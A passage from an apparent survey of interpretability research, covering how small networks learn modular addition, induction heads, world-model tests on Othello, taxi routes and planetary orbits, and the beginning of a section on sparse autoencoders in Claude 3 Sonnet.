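| Candidate answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
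|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | **1.00** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The first row is enough to pick out 1, but with a modulus of 113 the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. A network can widen the gap between right and wrong answers by adding faster waves, which put neighbouring numbers two, three or more steps apart on the circle. The waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

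### Checking the account

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights. They broke the embedding table down into waves and found that only six frequencies had any appreciable size. Later parts of the network used five of these. The combined matrix from the 512 neurons to the 113 answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

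The cosines and sines of the sum $a + b$ accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations along those ten directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the network relied on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. The 70% drop is especially good evidence because it suggests that the parts the explanation leaves out contributed only noise.

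### Clocks and pizzas

This algorithm became known as the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that very similar networks could add differently. They fixed the attention to weight the two numbers equally, and found that the network averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 4. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer, much as a direction picks out a slice of pizza. The MLP doubles the midpoint's angle, from 205.7 to 411.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. But some midpoints are close to the centre, and this weakens the score of the right answer by a factor of

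$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{7}\right|$$

The factor is 1.00 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three have the same answer. A clock network's output would have the same confidence for all three.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference as a test, with a modulus of 59. When they isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. Using several circles compensated for the network's weak pairs. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. But many networks had no clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

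In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different. They downloaded networks published by Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. The supposed clock had the same disc of midpoints as the pizza. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

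*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general procedure that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

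This dispute left the findings about the waves and the final scoring intact, but it changed the account of how the network combines the two inputs. The ablations at the output had not tested that step directly. A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine permutations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the wave algorithm to them, but according to McCracken and colleagues, other researchers then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm.

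### Proofs from explanations

Researchers can measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation covers by using the explanation to prove the network's accuracy. Running a small network on every input also proves its accuracy, but requires no understanding of how it works. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which cases can be treated together. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case.

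In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the algorithm learned by 151 one-layer networks trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each increase of one in a number multiplied its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number received most of the attention, and the network copied it to the output.

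| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Separate attention and copying parts, each checked case by case | 95.3% | 34 million |
| More of the explanation, with fewer cases checked | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks' actual accuracy was 99.9% throughout. The guarantees fell because the weights also contained many small irregularities that the explanation did not cover. These had little effect in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which their harmful effects all add up. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to applying the method more widely.

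Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used the same standard to fill a gap in the account of modular addition. Earlier studies had described what entered and left the MLP, but not how its neurons turned one into the other. In pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds to a wave with its own offset $\phi$, and that its output weights follow a wave with twice that offset. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

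$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $k$ is the wave's frequency in radians per step. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve. This explanation let Yip and colleagues prove limits on the MLP's error without running every pair of inputs.

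*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation as a majority vote among noisy neurons. The paper also explains why training produces waves. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest until it dominates.

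### From memory to principle?

After identifying the five frequencies that mattered, Nanda and colleagues tracked them through training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how badly it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied more and more on those frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised, but its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed because the memorised answers were still interfering. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved.

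Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A memorised table needs weights for each of its roughly 3,800 entries, but the same few waves work for every pair, so the waves can achieve a low loss with smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. However, the network that took Power and colleagues nearly a million steps grokked without explicit weight decay, so it is not always necessary.

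This resembles the argument that prediction is compression. Storing 3,800 answers at 6.8 bits each takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule for adding with five waves fits in a few lines. The resemblance is inexact because weight decay penalises large weights, not long descriptions. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports grokking outside neural networks, including in linear regression, and suggests that it may occur wherever a search is guided by both error and complexity.

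The delay in grokking matters less than the rule the network learns. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed grokking from arithmetic tasks and produced it on images and text. They attribute it to a mismatch between the weight sizes that suit the training data and those that suit unseen data. He et al. mostly trained their networks on the whole table modulo 23. The networks still learned waves, even though there were no unseen pairs and a lookup table would have been perfect.

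*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that a network can contain the rule long before it can use it to answer correctly. Some networks were trained on data with so many wrong answers that they scored only 0.40%, yet their waves' offsets were still largely correct. An idealised network built from those offsets scored 95.8%. That score depended partly on the researchers' knowledge of how the parts of the algorithm should fit together, but the offsets came from training.

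Beckmann and Queloz regard the modular addition circuit as a learned principle. This seems right, because one mechanism handles thousands of pairs that weren't in the training data. But the principle is narrow. The network has learned how 113 tokens are arranged in a cycle, and its training doesn't connect those tokens with quantities, hours or anything else people count.

### Induction heads

Researchers have also recovered a simple procedure from models trained on ordinary text. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer transformers that had attention but no MLPs. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the procedure predicts B. Suppose a story introduces someone called Tamsin Bligh, a name that never occurred in training, and later mentions "Tamsin" again. If each name is one token, the model can predict "Bligh" in three steps:

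1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at "Bligh" attends to the position just before it and copies information about "Tamsin" into the residual stream at "Bligh".
2. In the second layer, an "induction head" at the second "Tamsin" forms a query from that token. The key at "Bligh" now reflects the copied information about "Tamsin", so the two match, and most of the attention goes to "Bligh".
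3. The induction head copies the identity of "Bligh" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

One layer of attention isn't enough, because "Bligh" and the second "Tamsin" start with no information in common. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each can learn the procedure.

Elhage and colleagues could read this circuit from the weights by multiplying matrices together. For step 2, the relevant product is

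$$e_{y}^{\top}\;W_Q^{\top}W_K\;W_O^{\text{prev}}W_V^{\text{prev}}\;e_{x}$$

where $e_x$ is the embedding of the token that the first head copies and $e_y$ that of the current token. If the product tends to be large when $x$ and $y$ are the same token and small when they differ, the second head looks for places where the current token came just before. A second product, $W_U W_O W_V e_x$, with $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, gives the effect on every output score when the head attends to token $x$. If $x$ mainly raises its own score, the head copies.

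### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured this ability by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts their evidence from attention-only models with one to three layers. Induction heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse. For larger models with MLPs, their evidence was mainly correlational.

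Later work has narrowed the claim. People often use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples, such as giving the opposite of each word, but a lower loss at the 500th token may come largely from repeated names and phrases. *Which Attention Heads Matter* compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples share. Ablations showed that learning from examples depended mostly on function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step toward a more abstract mechanism.

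Induction heads are still good evidence that a model does more than reproduce counts from its training text. Researchers identify them with repeated sequences of random tokens, for which training could not have supplied useful counts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested how well the types of tokens in a text, and how often they occur together, predict where each head attends. Three induction heads were among the twenty heads whose attention departed most from these predictions. The previous-token heads whose output they use ranked near the bottom, as expected, since looking one position back does not depend on what the text is about. But an induction head would continue a string of nonsense as readily as Tamsin's name, so it gives the model a general rule about repetition but no knowledge of who Tamsin is.

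### Why these cases were tractable

A network with one or two layers has few places where a computation can happen. For modular addition, researchers could also run the network on every input, and they knew the right answer to each. Most importantly, mathematicians already had the tools to describe what the network was doing. Nanda and colleagues recognised the waves with the Fourier transform, which breaks any list of numbers into waves.

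Recovering a learned algorithm can depend on choosing the right mathematics, as it did for modular multiplication. Networks learned the task, but for some time their weights seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers thought the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which they had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$ and 5 is $3^5$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get $3^5$, which is 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the weights consisted of a few clean waves, because the network had turned multiplication into addition.

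A language model's weights could look disorderly for the same reason, so failing to find structure in them is weak evidence that there is none. But with language, nobody knows in advance which ordering or transform to try. No formula gives the right word after "The princess lost", there are far too many possible inputs to run them all, and a single prediction may draw on many circuits. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to tasks like modular addition. Researchers can regain some of the advantages of modular addition by training networks on sequences whose source they control, such as the moves of a board game.

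## Do networks trained only to predict sequences model what produced them?

When a network learns from board games, street maps or simulated planets, the experimenter knows the true state of what produced the data at every step. The experimenter can therefore train the network only to predict the next token, then compare its internals and outputs with that true state. All but one of the networks whose internals this section covers were trained this way, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, so any structure they contain came from learning to predict.

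Researchers use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the world's state and rules, but they don't all test for the same thing. Some check whether a probe can recover the state from the network's internals, or whether editing the represented state changes the predictions. Others ignore the internals and check whether the outputs fit one consistent set of rules, or whether the network can use those rules in a new task.

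### A network that reads only Othello moves

In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves. The models learned to predict legal moves, which suggested that they tracked the pieces, but the researchers did not look for a representation of the board inside them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for one in a model trained on a simpler game, Othello.

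Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but the list of moves doesn't record its colour.

The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move (the four central squares are already occupied). It starts training with no information about the board, such as the fact that B4 and C4 are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal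 predictions 5.17% of the time.

The network could not have memorised every game, since there are far too many. As a further check, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

### Finding the board and changing it

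Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Small non-linear probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 25% in an untrained network. The information therefore came from training, though it apparently wasn't stored in a simple form.

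The researchers tested whether the network used this information by editing it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, repeated this through the later layers, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The edits worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information to make its predictions, because it could not have learned what to predict for those boards from any game it had seen.

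The non-linear form came from the choice of labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. To recover its colour, a probe has to compute the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can do from the two separately. The network did not need to store colours, since the rules are the same for both players. Someone who tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the network barely represented the board.

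The right labels also made editing simple. When Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, the predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

They traced part of this representation to the weights. For each move, they multiplied its embedding by the value and output matrices of the first-layer attention heads, which gives the vector that a head writes when it attends to that move. The best-matching head's vector pointed mostly away from the probe's "empty" direction for the square the move filled, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The heads therefore copy information from earlier moves, which marks the squares those moves filled as occupied. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports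 that a linear probe can recover the board even from a single-layer Othello network.

The board does not explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are more likely to be legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

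### Many local rules

The network represents the board, but that does not tell us how it computes who owns each disc. A transformer cannot replay the game as a person would, updating the board after every move, because its early layers cannot use a board that was completed in a late layer at the previous move. Replaying 60 moves one after another would take far more than the network's eight layers.

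*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OthelloGPT works out the board by combining many small rules. One neuron in the second layer implements roughly this rule: if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. An earlier neuron suppresses the rule if B4 is empty. The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, and later layers then have to correct the board. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere.

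The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a particular move legal. The report identifies 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one move almost perfectly, and such neurons in three of the layers cover about 75% of all the patterns. In most of the later layers, ablating these neurons lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and had almost no effect on other moves.

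In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the game. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then ablated the neurons that detected one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the ablated pattern and 0.8% of the others. This roughly tenfold difference supports the rules, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, the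 circuits Maar found in 2025 that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow such local rules.

The local rules could be evidence that the network doesn't understand Othello, since a person needs only a single rule that applies to every line on the board. A commenter on the LessWrong report replied that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If those checks all ran at once, as they do in a transformer, the program might look like a set of unrelated rules. On this view, understanding depends on whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

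That reply is reasonable, but nobody has shown that such a description exists for Othello-GPT, and the network evidently had to learn many versions of the same rule separately. Its knowledge is far more general than a table of games but less unified than a person's. Even with these rules, the network still needs its internal representation of the board. Some neurons write to it and others read from it, which is why editing one square can change several predictions.

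Chess provides some evidence of a less piecemeal method. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine whose network treats each square of the board as a token. They found that the network represents the best moves for later turns, and that in some positions its choice of current move depends heavily on these representations. Leela, the exception mentioned earlier, receives the board as input and learned to play well. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but not that it would learn to do so from lists of moves.

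### The beliefs of an ideal observer

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but text usually leaves its causes uncertain, just as the coin tosses gave only a probability that the coin was biased. For such cases, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested the more demanding prediction that a network's activations should mirror the exact probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. Their paper, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calls a set of these probabilities a belief state.

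One of their examples is a machine that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer who starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of one third. After each token $x$, the observer updates the probability of each state $j$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(j) = \frac{\sum_i P(i)\,\Pr(x, j \mid i)}{\Pr(x)}$$

where $\Pr(x, j \mid i)$ is the chance that the machine, when in state $i$, outputs $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the first token is 0, it was either the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that happened to be 0 (probability 1/6). The observer therefore thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the fixed 1 comes next, and a one-third chance that the fixed 0 does.

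If the next token is 1, the observer can rule out the second possibility and knows that a random digit will follow. If the first two tokens are 1 and 0 instead, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer has different information about what comes after it. An ideal predictor has to preserve this difference because it affects later predictions.

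With three hidden states, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer on sequences from this process. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream that matched these points, and found one that showed the same fractal.

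A regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the paper reports several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared in the 80% of the data that the regression had not used. When the belief states were shuffled among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

A second experiment tested whether the network's activations contained more than its prediction for the next token. The training data came from a process that outputs two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. An ideal observer of this process can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token predictions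 (R² = 0.31). The representation was split across several layers.

This is some of the clearest support for the claim that prediction leads a network to represent hidden causes, because the theory specified an unusual shape in advance. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the belief states to update its predictions, so the Othello evidence is stronger on causal use. Good prediction does not require this linear form, either. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

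### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a much less favourable result with taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and generated directions between intersections, such as "north" and "east". They trained some networks on the shortest routes and others on random ones. The map had 4,580 intersections, and the largest network had 1.5 billion parameters.

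The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible directions for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues argue that producing legal next steps is weak evidence that a network has a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks a column at random without seeing the board will almost always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full. They therefore proposed two tests that go beyond the next step. For a network trained on routes, the first test is whether it allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The second is whether it allows different continuations after routes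 that lead to different places.

They also applied these tests to the two Othello networks. The table combines their results with Li and colleagues' error rates for Othello. The probe figures are for single squares in Othello and exact intersections in Manhattan.

| Test | Othello, random games | Othello, championship games | Taxi, random routes | Taxi, shortest routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 99.99% | 94.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
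| Probe recovers the state | 98% | 91% | 99% | 91% |
| Same state, same continuations | 98% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Finds continuations that distinguish two states | 100% | 27% | 100% | 20% |
| Valid to the end with random detours at 10% of steps | 97% | 5% | 100% | 8% |

In each detour, the experimenter replaced the network's choice with a random legal one. Detours at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes.

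The tests are not entirely fair to the networks trained on shortest routes and championship games, which scored low. They require a network to allow every legal continuation, but a network that has learned to predict sensible routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. The tests also begin with wandering routes or random games, which were not in these networks' training data. In championship Othello, the order of the moves might reveal something about the players, so an ideal predictor could make different predictions for the same board.

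None of this applies to the network trained on random routes, which still failed the same-state test half the time. The test is strict, because a single discrepancy in any of 30 sampled continuations counts as failure. A network that went wrong on one turn in a thousand would pass only about 22% of the time if each continuation had 50 turns. But the Othello network passed 98% of the time under the same procedure, so the standard can be met.

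The network's mistakes also did not fit any coherent map. Vafa and colleagues drew a map from its directions, adding a false street only when the directions could not fit the real ones. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

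Othello may be easier to learn consistently because its rules are the same everywhere, while a network has to learn Manhattan's streets one by one. Training can also affect consistency. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once improved the same-state score on shortest routes but made the network slightly worse at distinguishing different states. Adding latent semantic enhancement improved the score further without making the network any worse at distinguishing states.

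Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models available in 2024. GPT-4 correctly solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it accepted the same further statements after both sets in only 21% of the cases they tested.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force?

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

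They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that had already learned this law should need only a few examples. Its predicted forces were poor, however. When Vafa and colleagues used software to find a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and didn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

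The comparison model had an important advantage, though. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Like the gold and silver coins, planets of different mass therefore produce nearly the same data. This probably explains some of the error in the size of the forces, but it's harder to see how it could make distance irrelevant.

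Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. In the published network, the best linear map from token embeddings to positions had an R² of only 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represented space this poorly could hardly have calculated distances accurately.

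Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. What the networks represented then depended on how many past positions their input included.

| Past positions available | Linear probe for the force | Linear probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |

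With a long history, a network could fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it had to work out how the planet was accelerating. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

and everything on the right is already available except the acceleration $\mathbf a_t$, which is the force per unit of mass. The two-position network therefore had little choice but to calculate something equivalent to the force. These simulations also used the same solar mass throughout, which made the force depend only on position. And Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, and did not repeat the test of fine-tuning on forces, so their result answers only part of the original criticism.

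The network that predicts best need not be the one that has learned the deeper explanation. Networks given a longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two points. Both kinds of network represent something true about orbits. Newton's law would be more useful for predicting the path of a rocket or a falling apple, but the training data contained neither, so that advantage did not reduce the loss.

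### Do these results conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers use "world model" to mean different things. A probe of the taxi network shows that the network has information about the current intersection, while the same-state test shows that its predictions do not depend on that information consistently. Both results can hold because the network could represent the intersection accurately but have learned a poor map of the streets that leave it, or its predictions could also depend on irrelevant details of the route.

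Othello allows the best comparison because researchers have applied all the main tests to it. A network trained on random games passes three of them: probes recover the board, editing the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, and it predicts the same continuations for different games that reach the same board. In the fourth test, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned Othello networks on a few examples, and checked whether they gave the same label to two games that had reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of an untrained one. The trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at distinguishing different boards.

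Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a different type of network to output the whole board, its board often had some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real board.

This result is compatible with those of the other tests. The probes show that an Othello transformer represents nearly every square correctly, including squares that make no difference to the next move but may be needed to predict later ones. But it represents the squares separately, and a random label depends on all of them together, so the label may be hard to learn from this representation. The fine-tuning test measures how readily a network applies what it has learned to a new task, and a network can represent a state without organising it in a way that suits every task.

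The results count against the strongest version of Sutskever's argument, that predicting accurately means understanding the reality behind the data. Networks trained to predict have learned detailed representations of hidden states that influence their predictions, but they have also predicted next steps almost perfectly from an incoherent map. The variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal. Networks trained on random games and random routes behaved more consistently than those trained on expert games and shortest routes, probably because they had to handle states that sensible players and drivers avoid.

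Researchers can't run most of these tests in the same form on ordinary text, because nobody can list the possible states of the world it describes or calculate what an ideal observer would believe about them. Shai and colleagues point out that representing these beliefs in full would take more dimensions than a language model's residual stream has. A language model could therefore hold only a compressed version, and their theory does not yet cover what the model would leave out.

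## What has been found inside large language models?

Researchers studying the Othello network knew that the board has 64 squares, so they could train a probe for each one. Nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in a language model. Researchers who guess wrong can also miss an orderly representation, as happened at first with the Othello network. Since 2023, much of the research on large models has therefore used methods that find features without anyone labelling them first.

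### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, comes from dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996. They described each image as a sum of a few simple patterns from a large set. A sparse autoencoder does the same for each of a model's activation vectors. If a model stores its features in superposition, a large enough sample of these vectors should reveal the features' directions.

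The autoencoder is a second, much simpler network with two layers. The first layer turns an activation vector $x$ into a strength for each feature, and sets negative values to zero:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

The second layer has a direction $d_i$ for each feature, and tries to rebuild the vector by adding up those directions according to their strengths:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

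Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, penalizes the total strength of the active features. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could rebuild every vector perfectly from meaningless directions.

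In the earlier example, three features are stored 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. When only the second is active, the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains this direction rebuilds the vector with one feature of strength 1, at a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary with only the four directions along the axes needs two features, of strengths 0.5 and 0.87, at a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the dictionary with the real feature.

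The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strong features and miss the weakest ones. If one feature of strength $s$ is active alone, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives it a strength of $s-\lambda/2$.

In 2023, two groups showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with room for about 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

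### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the 34 million features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the passages that activate it most strongly mention the bridge. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text behind about 1,000 activations matched the bridge, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations scored high and the weak ones much lower.

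They found it harder to measure how reliably the feature responds to the bridge. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, without any English. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

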